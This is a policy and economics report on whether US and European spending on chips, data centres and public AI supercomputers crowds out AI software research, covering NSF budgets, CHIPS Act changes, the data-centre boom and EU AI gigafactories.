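The administration halved the NSF's own chip research, so it was probably not moving research money into chips. Federal research money more likely went to defence. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* describes a shift from civilian agencies to the military in the 2026 request, and Congress largely gave the Department of Defense the research funds it asked for.

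Congress's refusal did not fully protect the NSF, because the agency still has to distribute the money. It reportedly lost a third of its staff between January and July 2025. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the agency was more than a billion dollars behind on grants with days left in the fiscal year. The New York Times then reported that the NSF had withheld $1.4 billion, about a fifth of its main research budget (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds*, 2026).

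UA.News' *Lofgren questions NSF over $1.4 billion for research* cites the Times's sources as saying the administration wanted to use the money for other priorities, including AI and quantum computing. An NSF spokesman said the agency had moved the funds to its own priorities, in line with the administration's. If the sources are right, AI research may end up with more money, and biology or geology with less. That would be a kind of crowding out, but AI software would benefit from it.

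For 2027, the administration requested $3.96 billion for the NSF. The House Appropriations Committee approved $7 billion, and in mid-November 2026 the Senate's bill proposed $8.83 billion. Congress passed none of its regular spending bills before the fiscal year began. A stopgap law keeps the agencies running until 11 December, and the Stand Up for Science Foundation described both the sums and their conditions as unsettled. Judging by the last two rounds, Congress will probably appropriate close to flat funding for the NSF. It is less certain how much of that money will reach researchers, so the Senate's draft sets requirements for how quickly the NSF must announce funding opportunities.

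### Competition inside the science budget

The science half of the Act caused some crowding out. It gave the NSF a new directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships, which helps turn research into products. Congress authorised $20 billion for the directorate over five years, on top of $61 billion for the rest of the NSF. The directorate started its work, but the extra money didn't arrive.

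Widder, a long-standing advocate for the NSF, compared its accounts for 2024 and 2026. The research budget was $7,176.5 million in both years. Within it, the new directorate grew by 46 percent, from $618 million to $901 million, while the six older research directorates lost a combined $860 million, or 16 percent. The social sciences lost 40 percent, biology 27 percent and engineering 17 percent. Congress had said that no directorate should fall more than 5 percent below its 2024 level, but all six of the older ones did, including computer science.

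The new directorate gained only about a third of what the older ones lost. Most of the rest went to cross-cutting programmes, administration and polar research. Unlike the chip grants, these activities drew on the same fixed account as the research they displaced, so the first two conditions for crowding out hold. It is less clear whether the third does. In 2025, 41 percent of the new directorate's money went to small businesses, as the law required, and some of them presumably write software.

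*Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder, 2026) traces the same pattern back twenty years, with Congress repeatedly passing authorisation laws that gave the NSF new duties without the money to carry them out. Large authorisations are therefore risky for an agency, because if the money doesn't come, it has to pay for the new duties out of its existing budget.

### Intel, Natcast and the turn to AI computing

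The Act's chip funding did not depend on yearly votes in Congress, but the administration could still change how it was used. In August 2025 Intel, the largest American chip manufacturer, announced that the government would buy about 10 percent of the company for $8.9 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion came from CHIPS Act grants that Intel had won but not yet received. Congress had already appropriated the money, so the deal took nothing from the science agencies.

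Chip research fared worse than the factories. The law called for a National Semiconductor Technology Center, where companies and universities could develop new chips together, and the Biden administration had chosen a non-profit, Natcast, to run it. In August 2025 the Department of Commerce declared that arrangement unlawful and moved to take back up to $7.4 billion, most of the $11 billion for chip research. An appropriation had protected the money from Congress for three years, but the department that managed it could still try to withdraw it.

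Chip production benefited more clearly than hardware as a whole. Hardware research lost its central institution, Natcast, in the same month that the government bought a stake in a hardware manufacturer. A month earlier, Congress had raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25 to 35 percent.

In the summer of 2026 the Commerce Department changed direction again and announced letters of intent worth $874 million for seven companies. Cytera sees this as a deliberate move from subsidising factories to supporting a broad range of AI computing technology. GlobalFoundries could receive up to $300 million to develop equipment that moves data using light. Kepler could get up to $245 million for AI memory, and Multibeam up to $140 million for machines that help stack and connect chips.

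These are sensible targets if the aim is more useful compute. An AI processor often sits idle while it waits for data from memory or another chip, so faster links can raise a data centre's output without better processors. Cytera welcomes the change because the United States will never make every part of the supply chain at home and should focus on the bottlenecks. But $874 million is only about 2 percent of the original factory fund, and nearly all of it is for hardware. The one software project on the list detects counterfeit or malicious chip components. None of this money pays for better AI algorithms, although researchers may eventually benefit from the machines.

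### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy, is the administration's programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI. In March 2026 the department offered $293 million to teams from national laboratories, universities and companies to apply AI to more than 20 problems in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and manufacturing. Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, reports that first-phase awards range from $500,000 to $750,000 and second-phase awards from $6 million to $15 million over three years. If all the money went to second-phase awards, it would cover about 20 to 49 projects.

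Genesis supports software work, since its teams have to adapt models and prepare data for each problem. But it mostly pays people to use AI in other sciences, while the NSF also pays for research on AI itself and the mathematics behind it. The Genesis offer is also about one-sixteenth the size of the $4.8 billion cut that the White House proposed for the NSF in 2027.

Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official under Biden, told Liu that Genesis was worthwhile but no substitute for the NSF, whose grants had for decades supported the research behind today's AI. He also expects future advances in AI to come partly from biologists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists. An NSF representative called the two agencies' work complementary. Both views can be right if Congress funds both programmes, but the administration's budget would cut the NSF's funding by more than half.

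Darío Gil, the official in charge of Genesis, has been outspoken about a different shortage, the government's lack of AI supercomputers.

### Computing power for universities

University researchers have the same problem, but worse. A doctoral student with an idea for a better training method has to test it by training one model with it and another without it. She then has to repeat the comparison with larger models, because a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one. A run that takes a company one day on 1,000 chips would take her 100 days on ten, if the work divided perfectly, so she could finish about three a year. More chips would help her much more than a colleague would.

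In *Two Gaps America Must Close to Win the AI Race*, Kennedy (2025), a former university president, argues that American policy has overlooked hardware spending that would directly support software research. He supports the government's investment in chips, factories and data centres, but also wants a National Academic Compute Fund. Companies already lend universities some computing power, but he warns that they can withdraw it when markets change, steer research toward their own interests or restrict what researchers publish.

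Kennedy bases his case partly on history, but he slightly overstates the universities' role. He credits the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to the University of Toronto and Google, although nearly all its inventors worked at Google. A better example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures that researchers at Princeton and Stanford built and that helped start the modern boom in neural networks. But its main contribution was data, and building it did not require a huge computer. Universities can still do important AI work without much compute, but they cannot easily test whether an idea works at the scale companies use.

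The main federal answer is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot programme at the NSF. It gives researchers access to computers, data and AI models that agencies and companies contribute. For 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended $30 million for the pilot, and its House counterpart recommended $25 million. If an advanced AI chip costs $30,000, the Senate's figure would buy 1,000 of them, with nothing left for servers, electricity or staff. One percent of the chip factory fund is 13 times the Senate's figure.

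The chip factories do little to fill this gap. A new factory in Arizona may eventually make the supply of AI chips larger or more secure, but a university still has to buy the chips or rent time on them, competing with companies that have far more money. A dollar spent on NAIRR would almost certainly help academic software research more than a dollar spent on a factory. The factory grants may still be justified, since Congress funded them mainly to protect the country's chip supply.

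Universities would need money for researchers as well as compute. Eric Yu, an AI researcher at the University of North Carolina, told Liu that his computer science department had limited recruitment to three graduate researchers since 2024 because it lacked funding, and that many professors who relied on NSF grants had recruited nobody the year before. This is one person's account, but it matches the fall in the NSF's budget that year. Departments that stop taking students will have fewer people to use any new machines.

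The administration's 2026 budget request would have made this imbalance much worse. It asked for $201 million to continue building a supercomputing centre at the University of Texas at Austin, which will serve researchers across the country, and $346 million for all of the NSF's computer science research, down from $989 million. The supercomputer was already under construction, so part of the difference reflects earlier commitments. The NSF would still have paid for a large new machine while cutting grants to many of its potential users. Of all the budget proposals since 2022, this came closest to putting hardware ahead of software, and Congress rejected the cuts.

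## The data-centre boom: competition for capital, electricity and memory chips

In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent about four times the CHIPS and Science Act's entire chip fund on data centres. A boom of this size competes with the rest of the economy for money, electricity, chips and people, so other activities almost certainly get less of them. The crowding-out claim is true only if software research loses out, and in most cases something else does, such as housing, cars or cheap household electricity.

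### How much the companies spend

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four companies' plans for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion, up from at least $640 billion in January. The table compares this spending with free cash flow, the money a company has left from its operations after capital expenditure. The cash-flow figures are from the Financial Times, as cited in Finance.ua's *Tech Giants Lost $900 Billion in Value Because of AI*.

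| Billions of dollars | Capital expenditure, third quarter of 2026 | Planned for all of 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 220 | –33.5 |
| Google | 51.4 | 195–205 | –9.1 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 170 | 18.6 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 135–145 | –2.1 |
| Total | 210.2 | 720–740 | –26.1 |

These are worldwide totals, and some of the spending is unrelated to AI. Amazon's $78.7 billion, for example, includes its warehouses, and its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion. Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about $1 trillion in 2027.

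Until recently the four companies could pay for all this out of their own profits. Now three of them spend more than they take in, so they borrow and sell shares. Alphabet, Google's parent company, issued $28.7 billion of debt and sold $12.4 billion of shares in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). LaC News24's *Big Tech, Record Profits but Wall Street Trembles* (2026) reports that the four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year. By selling bonds, these companies now compete directly with everyone else who needs credit.

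### Permits, land and tax breaks

Private companies pay for nearly all of the build-out, but governments have made it easier. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and to offer federal land for them. Neither measure takes much from a research budget. State tax breaks cost more. Madyson Fitzgerald's *Data center tax breaks are on the chopping block in some states* reports that at least 37 states offer incentives to data centres, and that one tax break in Virginia costs the state about $1.6 billion a year. That is more than the NSF's computer science directorate had to spend nationwide in 2024, although Virginia might well have spent the money on something other than research, such as roads.

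The CHIPS Act's chip tax credit is a less obvious form of help. Michel (2026) called it the data-centre subsidy that nobody was talking about in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, a Cato Institute article from November 2026. He argued that the easiest way for Congress to stop subsidising the AI build-out was to let the credit expire on schedule. In *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies*, he defended the tax breaks data centres use that are open to businesses in general, such as sales tax exemptions for business inputs.

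*Section 48D Deadline Is Near*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that data centres cannot claim the tax credit and that new factories qualify only if construction begins by the end of 2026. A data centre benefits only if the credit makes chips cheaper. That could happen in the long run, as more factories open and compete. While chips are scarce, though, their price depends mostly on what buyers will pay, so a manufacturer can keep the credit as profit.

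The credit also does nothing for chips made abroad. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimates in *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout* that American data centres will install more than $1.4 trillion of semiconductors by 2030, most of them imported. So Michel is probably right that the credit helps data centres a little, but for now chip makers get most of the benefit.

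In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to extend the CHIPS Act tax credit to builders of AI data centres, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI calls for CHIPS Act tax credit to be extended* (2025). The request also suggests that the existing credit does not cover them. At 35 percent, the extended credit would cost the Treasury $35 billion for every $100 billion of data-centre spending, or four times the NSF's annual budget. A subsidy that large might compete with research funding, but the credit still covers only factories.

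Tech Times' *Chip Industry Presses Congress to Extend the Tax Credit* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association and 17 allied groups asked Congress to extend the tax credit's deadline and to cover chip design and research as well. A credit for design would be more relevant to software than a credit for factories, because chip designers do much of their work in code and some could work on AI instead.

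Data centres benefit directly from bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment from its taxable profit in the first year. Without it, a company that buys $100 million of servers must spread the deduction over several years. At a tax rate of 21 percent, the company saves $21 million either way, but bonus depreciation gives it the money sooner. Senator Mark Warner has proposed ending bonus depreciation for AI data centres, which would raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). That is about $3 billion a year, or 0.4 percent of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026. His bill exempts data centres that meet a green-building standard, so the full tax break is worth more than this, but it would have to be worth many times more to explain the boom.

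### Capital: who loses when AI companies borrow

When an economy is near full employment, a surge in borrowing pushes up interest rates, and other borrowers drop projects that are no longer profitable. In his October 2026 essay *AI Versus Everything Else*, Krugman argues that data centres are now doing this to the rest of the American economy. He finds that business investment in information-processing equipment and software has risen as a share of GDP since the start of 2023, while all other business investment has fallen as a share of GDP. Both rose during the technology boom of the 1990s, which he attributes mostly to large inflows of foreign money. He sees no such inflow this time.

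Krugman names housing, offices and factories among the sectors that have lost out, while software belongs to a category that grew and that also includes servers. His data therefore don't support the idea that AI hardware has displaced software investment, but they don't rule it out, because a large enough rise in spending on servers could hide a fall in spending on software. Krugman explains that AI companies keep borrowing because high interest rates matter less for a processor that will be out of date in a few years than for a building that lasts for decades. The same reasoning applies to most software, which also ages quickly.

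Other economists find a smaller effect. Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* reports that economists at Goldman Sachs see AI displacing other investment, but less than people commonly think. Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates* says the five largest investors in data centres may spend close to $1 trillion in 2027, while total private investment is about $5.5 trillion. An economist quoted in Business Today's *US AI boom raises crowding out fears* calls the pattern "consistent with crowding out", but the timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the fall in other investment. Tariffs could also have discouraged people from building factories.

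One of Goldman's mechanisms comes closer to the critics' claim. The companies that build data centres, and the customers who buy AI services from them, are spending less on other technology. A bank with a fixed technology budget might pay for an AI coding assistant by cancelling its contract for an accounting program. The accounting program's maker loses revenue, but the money goes to other software, so the shift hurts parts of the software industry without hurting AI research.

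The best evidence on research spending comes from a San Francisco Fed study, *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (Kalyani and Li, 2026), which used the language of quarterly earnings calls to measure optimism about AI among publicly traded American firms. All the growth in capital spending and R&D came from the largest companies that were positive about AI, so hardware and research grew together in that group. R&D did not grow among the remaining firms, which may have been held back by higher borrowing costs or had less reason to invest.

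This concentration could be a problem even if total research spending rises. In *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises*, a post on the New York Fed's blog, Lenzu (2026) warns that winner-take-all competition may reduce the diversity of research. A few companies with similar data centres have good reasons to work on similar methods, and a small firm with an unusual idea may struggle to raise money. The harm would then come more from large firms drawing money away from small ones than from hardware drawing it away from software.

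Venture funding for software start-ups is harder to judge. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) warns against comparing venture capital with corporate capital expenditure, because they are different statistical categories. Such comparisons can also count the same money twice. If investors put $100 million into an AI start-up that spends $60 million on renting chips, the $60 million becomes revenue for a cloud company, which may use it to buy more chips. The same dollars then appear both as venture funding for software and as investment in hardware. Figures on total investment cannot show crowding out; one would need to find start-ups with promising software that failed to raise money because investors preferred data centres.

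### Electricity: waiting for the grid

A company that wants to build a large data centre asks the local utility for a connection. Engineers check whether the area's power stations, lines and transformers can handle the load, and if they can't, someone has to build more. Each request can affect the result for later ones, so applicants wait in a queue. Developers often apply in several places and build wherever they get power first, so the queue includes projects that will never be built, and utilities struggle to tell which ones will.

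Delays cost data-centre companies so much that they can outbid most other electricity users. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a company should be willing to pay at least double American power prices to open a data centre one year sooner. Losing typical state tax incentives would cost it about 60 percent as much as a year's delay. Few factories could pay twice as much for electricity and stay in business.

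Money does not always get data centres built. Dorsey and Wagoner (2026), in *Slowing data center construction signals the need for pro-growth reforms*, cite a Bloomberg report that developers had cancelled or delayed half of all planned data-centre construction at the beginning of 2026. They blame the grid and local building bans for the slowdown, and argue for looser rules. According to Akin, voters favoured limits on data centres in 52 of 53 local ballot measures in the 2026 midterm elections.

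Households are the most visible losers, because utilities can spread the cost of new lines and power stations over everyone's bills. Zoffer's *America Needs a Social Contract for Data Centres* describes legislation before the Senate that would make data centres pay for their use of existing power lines and for any extra capacity they need. Zoffer, a former economic adviser to President Biden, thinks the industry can afford it. In Ireland, the competition has gone far enough that data centres used 22 percent of the country's electricity in 2024.

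AI researchers use large amounts of electricity only through data centres, so they may be better off when a data centre takes power from a steelworks. They can still lose when data centres compete with each other. If a company that serves chatbots to customers gets the last available grid connection in a region, a university that wants to expand its supercomputer has to wait. Other computing would then be crowding out software research. A smaller build-out would help the university only if its supercomputer moved up the queue as a result.

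### Memory chips: who pays more

AI processors need memory that can supply data very quickly. Manufacturers provide this with high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of it, as well as most of the ordinary memory in computers, phones and cars. New factories take years to build, so when these companies use more of their capacity for AI, they make less ordinary memory and its price rises.

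Krugman writes of a "RAM apocalypse" that is hurting car makers and the personal computer industry, among others. Data-centre owners are also paying more, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies expects shortages, particularly of memory, to raise the cost of the build-out further. Data-centre owners can pass some of this cost on to their customers or accept lower profits for a while, but a car maker may have to stop its production line for lack of a cheap chip.

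A direct loss to software research is easiest to see with memory. A university department with $1 million could buy 20 servers at $50,000 each, including $10,000 for memory. If the price of memory tripled, each server would cost $70,000 and the department could buy only 14, so its researchers could run 30 percent fewer experiments. These prices are invented, but any department with a fixed equipment grant can buy fewer servers when memory prices rise. The first two conditions for crowding out would hold, since researchers and data centres need the same chips and the data centres have driven up the price.

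The chips that the university cannot afford go into machines that AI laboratories use, partly for research. The loss is therefore greater for academic research, which other researchers can read and build on, than for AI research as a whole. Expensive memory also gives developers more reason to write software that needs less of it, for example through quantization.

### Staff: are companies cutting jobs to pay for chips?

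Microsoft said in the third quarter of 2026 that it would cut 4,800 jobs, and in October it offered voluntary exits to as many as 60,000 employees, according to Ynet's *Alphabet Missed Its Quarterly Forecasts and Burned Cash at a High Rate*. Finance.ua describes the offer as a way to trim the budget. Neither report quotes Microsoft as saying that it is reducing staff to pay for processors.

Companies may cut jobs to pay for data centres or because AI can do the work. A company that is short of cash needs to save on pay whether or not AI can replace the people who leave, while one that automates a job would cut it even if its data centres cost nothing. Automation isn't crowding out, because the work still gets done. A company can have both motives, so it is hard to tell from the number of jobs lost why it made the cuts.

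When Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts weren't really about money and weren't yet about AI, and attributed them to the company's culture. His statement is weak evidence because he had an obvious reason not to say that Amazon was cutting jobs to pay for chips, but it is more direct than guesses about his motives.

The financial explanation is doubtful because job cuts would save too little to fund much of the build-out. If each of the 4,800 Microsoft jobs cost $300,000 a year, a generous guess, the company would save about $1.4 billion a year, enough for three days of capital expenditure at its third-quarter rate. If a tenth of the 60,000 accepted the offer, their pay would cover less than four more days. The cuts might still reassure investors worried about profits.

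The companies' cash flows don't fit the explanation well either. Microsoft was the only one of the four with positive free cash flow. Google, whose free cash flow was negative, increased its workforce by 7.7 percent to about 204,800. If data centres were forcing companies to cut staff, one would expect more pressure at Google than at Microsoft.

Even if some companies did cut software jobs to pay for chips, other software firms would find it easier to hire engineers, the opposite of the effect Goolsbee found in the defence build-up. Software research would suffer if the dismissed people had been doing it and nobody else hired them, but the totals don't show how many of them worked on AI research.

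Chip factories seem to have more trouble attracting people. Philip Wong, a Stanford professor and former chief scientist at TSMC, looked at where his former doctoral students worked. According to The Business Times' *Why Trump's tech dreams are quietly crumbling*, only 17 percent worked at chip manufacturers. The rest had gone to firms that design or use chips, such as Nvidia and Google, or to other industries. These are one professor's students, but all of them had the skills to make chips in a factory.

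### What AI software companies get in return

The strongest reply to the crowding-out claim is that these data centres supply AI software companies with their main input. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 processors at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

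OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between serving customers and R&D, which includes training its models. If the same split applied at the end of the year, its researchers had the equivalent of about 870,000 processors, more than twice as many as the entire company had a year before. The hardware boom therefore did not reduce the computing power available to them. Whether they needed more chips or more colleagues is a separate question about how a laboratory divides its budget.

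High computing costs also encourage software research. Meta told investors that its Muse AI models are very expensive to run and that it expects to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Some of that gain may come from better chips, but a company that spends $140 billion a year on capital projects also has a strong reason to pay good researchers to make its software more efficient.

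Investors pay for the hardware because of current and expected revenue from AI software. Google's cloud revenue was $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 103 percent from a year earlier, partly because of demand for AI from other businesses. Revenue from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, rose 48 percent. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) calculates that, at current prices and rates of use, the services sold from new data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment has so far. If customers stopped paying for AI software, investors would withhold much of the money for data centres, but they would not necessarily put it into algorithm research instead.

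However, the expected revenue may not arrive. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026) warns that the five largest American technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending. At the end of September, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Some of the demand is also circular, because chip and cloud companies invest in customers that then spend the money on the investors' products. In a hostile opinion column, *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, Horowitz cites the International Monetary Fund on 14 such deals, which linked about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt to $1.4 trillion of promised revenue.

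A crash would hurt software companies too, because they depend on the same investors and suppliers. It might leave cheap computing power for universities and start-ups, but not for long. About 65 percent of Google's recent spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which the company assigns a useful life of six years. The buildings and power connections would last much longer.

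The same dependence complicates attempts to limit the boom. Senator Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Senate Finance Committee in 2027, has drafted a tax on revenue from data-centre services. His draft would also deny data-centre investments the federal tax credit for research. He has not set a rate, but Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego favours 10 percent. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If cloud companies passed on a 10 percent tax in full, that compute would cost OpenAI another $5 billion, some of which would come out of its research.

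## Public AI computers in the European Union and Britain

Europe has no technology companies that invest in data centres on the scale of Amazon or Google, so the European Union (EU) and Britain have tried to build large AI computers with public money. Spending on these machines may compete with funding for researchers, and ministers must justify their choices. The EU has pressed ahead with a large building programme, although critics doubt that enough people will use the computers. Britain shelved two computing projects in August 2024 and funded both again ten months later.

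### The Chips Act and its 20 percent target

The EU's first large hardware programme of the 2020s was for making chips rather than using them. After a shortage following the COVID-19 pandemic showed how much Europe depended on foreign factories, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the European Chips Act in 2022. Belga's *EU's microchip strategy "needs urgent reality check", says Court of Auditors* puts the estimated investment at €86 billion. The EU adopted the Act in September 2023. It serves a target for 2030, which the Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet, gives as at least 20 percent of world production of cutting-edge and sustainable chips by value.

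The EU will almost certainly miss this target. In *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025), the European Court of Auditors, the EU's spending watchdog, called it overly ambitious and very unlikely to be met. EUbusiness cites a July 2024 forecast by the Commission itself, in which Europe's share rises from 9.8 percent in 2022 to 11.7 percent in 2030. That is less than a fifth of the increase the target requires. The auditors noted that the Commission had a limited mandate and limited resources, so the outcome depended mostly on national governments and companies. Much of the funding goes to a few large firms, so one cancelled factory can set back the whole industry. The auditors also criticised the EU for starting without an impact assessment or clearly defined targets.

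The Act probably does little to help or hurt AI software. The auditors said its success depends partly on a skilled workforce, but few chip engineers would otherwise be doing AI research. European AI developers also gain little from the Act for now, because the EU expects its new AI computers to run largely on American chips.

### Seven gigafactories

EuroHPC JU, a joint undertaking through which the EU and national governments buy supercomputers, supports 19 "AI Factories" in 16 countries and puts the investment at €2.6 billion. Their most powerful machine, JUPITER in Germany, has the capacity of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 processors. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) places it among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers.

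In February 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced much larger "AI gigafactories", where she expected the most advanced very large models to be developed. The invitation to bid followed in July 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) provide for up to seven sites in two sizes. The table counts chips in H100 equivalents.

| Per site | Medium (four sites) | Large (three sites) |
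|---|---|---|
| Chips at opening, minimum | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Chips after expansion, minimum | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Power for computing after expansion, minimum | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money for the opening phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money for the expansion | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

National governments must at least match the EU's contribution, which brings public funding to as much as €10 billion. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that the Commission expects at least €20 billion more from private investors. However, only about €1 billion of the EU's share is firm, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which governments have not yet agreed on.

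These machines are big by European standards but not by American ones. If companies build all seven sites to the minimum size, Europe will gain the equivalent of 600,000 H100 processors, about a third of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. One large site would roughly match OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2023.

A consortium of companies pays to build and run the site, and public authorities commit to buying computing time there for an initial five years, starting when it opens. At an illustrative price of €2 for an hour on one chip, the €400 million of EU and national money for the opening phase of a large site would buy 200 million chip-hours, enough to keep about 4,600 chips busy day and night for five years. That is 11 percent of the site's chips, and the consortium would have to find other customers for the rest.

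The EU also caps its contribution at 17 percent of what a site spends on computing infrastructure. To receive the full €1 billion over both phases, a large site would have to spend about €5.9 billion on that infrastructure alone. EuroHPC JU's indicative minimum for a whole gigafactory is €4 billion to €5 billion, so many bidders may get less than the full amount.

Part of the money pays for software, although critics describe the scheme as a hardware programme. At medium sites, the authorities will initially split their computing time equally between managed platforms, on which developers build and train models, and ready-to-use AI services for small businesses and public offices. At large sites the split is 60 to 40. Bidders must also plan for European-controlled cloud and AI software that is working within four years of the site's opening. The tender only encourages them to try to use European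 chips.

### Deadlines that keep moving

Companies originally had until 12 November 2026 to bid. In late October EuroHPC JU extended the deadline to 3 December after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Companies tend to submit large bids at the last moment, so having none three weeks before the deadline is weak evidence of a problem. The later delays suggest more serious trouble. In early November, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures and commit their share. By the end of the month, the deadline for large sites had moved to 30 December to give bidders more time to prepare, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para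 las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, called the November delay very regrettable but said governments had asked for it. She told reporters in Lisbon she hoped projects could start within a year, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). Once the EU signs the contracts, companies have up to 18 months to open a site, so the first gigafactories are unlikely to be running before 2028.

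Some companies remain interested. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* describes a planned bid for linked sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, and other groups are forming around Telefónica in Spain and around Orange and Iliad in France. Others have lost some interest. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, is building its own data centre near Berlin without waiting for subsidies. Deutsche Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, said it would take part only if industry and government customers guaranteed demand. Telefónica was considering a stake of only 10 to 15 percent, according to The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart*.

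### Who would use the machines?

Bertin Martens of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, raised the main objection within weeks of the announcement. He asked in Gulf Today's *The issues facing Europe's AI gigafactories* (2025) what would follow if Europe built the computer and trained a model on it: "once it’s ready, what do we do with it?"

The Berlin think tank interface distinguishes two business models for large clusters of AI chips. The owner can rent most of a cluster to one big customer, usually a frontier laboratory, or sell smaller amounts to many customers. The gigafactory plan resembles the first model, which works in the United States because most frontier laboratories are there, but Europe has too few of them. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose*, which summarises the same research, concludes that the EU focused too much on its past shortage of computing power and overlooked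 demand.

Many small customers could together use all of a gigafactory's capacity, but they would not need a facility that large. Training a very large model requires tens of thousands of chips with fast connections between them, which is why a gigafactory puts them all in one place. A hospital or machine-tool maker that wants to run an existing model can use a few chips in an ordinary data centre. By late 2025 Julia Hess, who worked on the interface study, told Science|Business that the original goal of training frontier models was no longer really being considered in the short term.

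More recent but weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays a report in which unnamed participants in the tender said that very few companies wanted to rent computing power to train their own models. Experts in that report estimated that about 30 percent of demand was for training and 70 percent for running models, and complained that the tender required an even split. The complaint partly misreads the tender, which applies the even split only to the time that public authorities buy at medium sites. That split is between development platforms and finished services, not between training and running models.

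The Commission has two replies. Virkkunen called access to large-scale computing power "a strategic necessity for Europe" in ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier emphasised control more than size, saying in Techzine's *EU's €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash* that the point was "sovereign compute", because European industry wanted its data protected under European law, without interference from other countries.

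Regnier's reply is reasonable for companies with sensitive data, but it supports having computers in Europe under European control, not necessarily computers of this size. The tender also weakens his reply by letting large customers, such as American cloud companies, sell services from their part of a gigafactory without meeting all the sovereignty rules. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure the hardware, so the sites will still depend on American suppliers.

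Virkkunen also points to the response to an informal call in 2025, when the Commission expected four or five proposals and received 77. Those proposals came from organisations that wanted to build or host gigafactories, so they are weaker evidence of demand than a list of companies ready to pay for computing time would be. Queues for Europe's existing public supercomputers would not prove that customers would pay either, because researchers generally use those machines free of charge, while a gigafactory has to sell most of its computing time.

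### What came out of the existing machines

Mistral, a French start-up, is Europe's best-known AI company. It built its early model Mistral 7B on Leonardo, a public EU supercomputer in Italy, according to S&P Global (2025). Mistral also complained about a lack of computing power in Europe and has since announced a $1.2 billion investment in a data centre in Sweden.

Both sides can cite Mistral's example. A public computer helped the company get started, and it then wanted more compute, as defenders of hardware spending would expect. But Mistral soon raised money for its own machines, so the customer best suited to a gigafactory may not need one. Start-ups that cannot yet borrow may benefit more, if Europe has enough of them. Experts in *The AI Gigafactory*, a published discussion, doubted that many European start-ups want to develop large general-purpose models.

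Software can also make public machines hard to use. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video tools, told S&P Global that EU supercomputers have specific software stacks, the layers of programs through which users run their work. Companies can move programs between commercial clouds much more easily. A company that develops a product on a supercomputer may therefore have to rework it before selling it. Better software would make the existing machines more useful without more chips, so the tender's emphasis on managed platforms is one of its more promising features.

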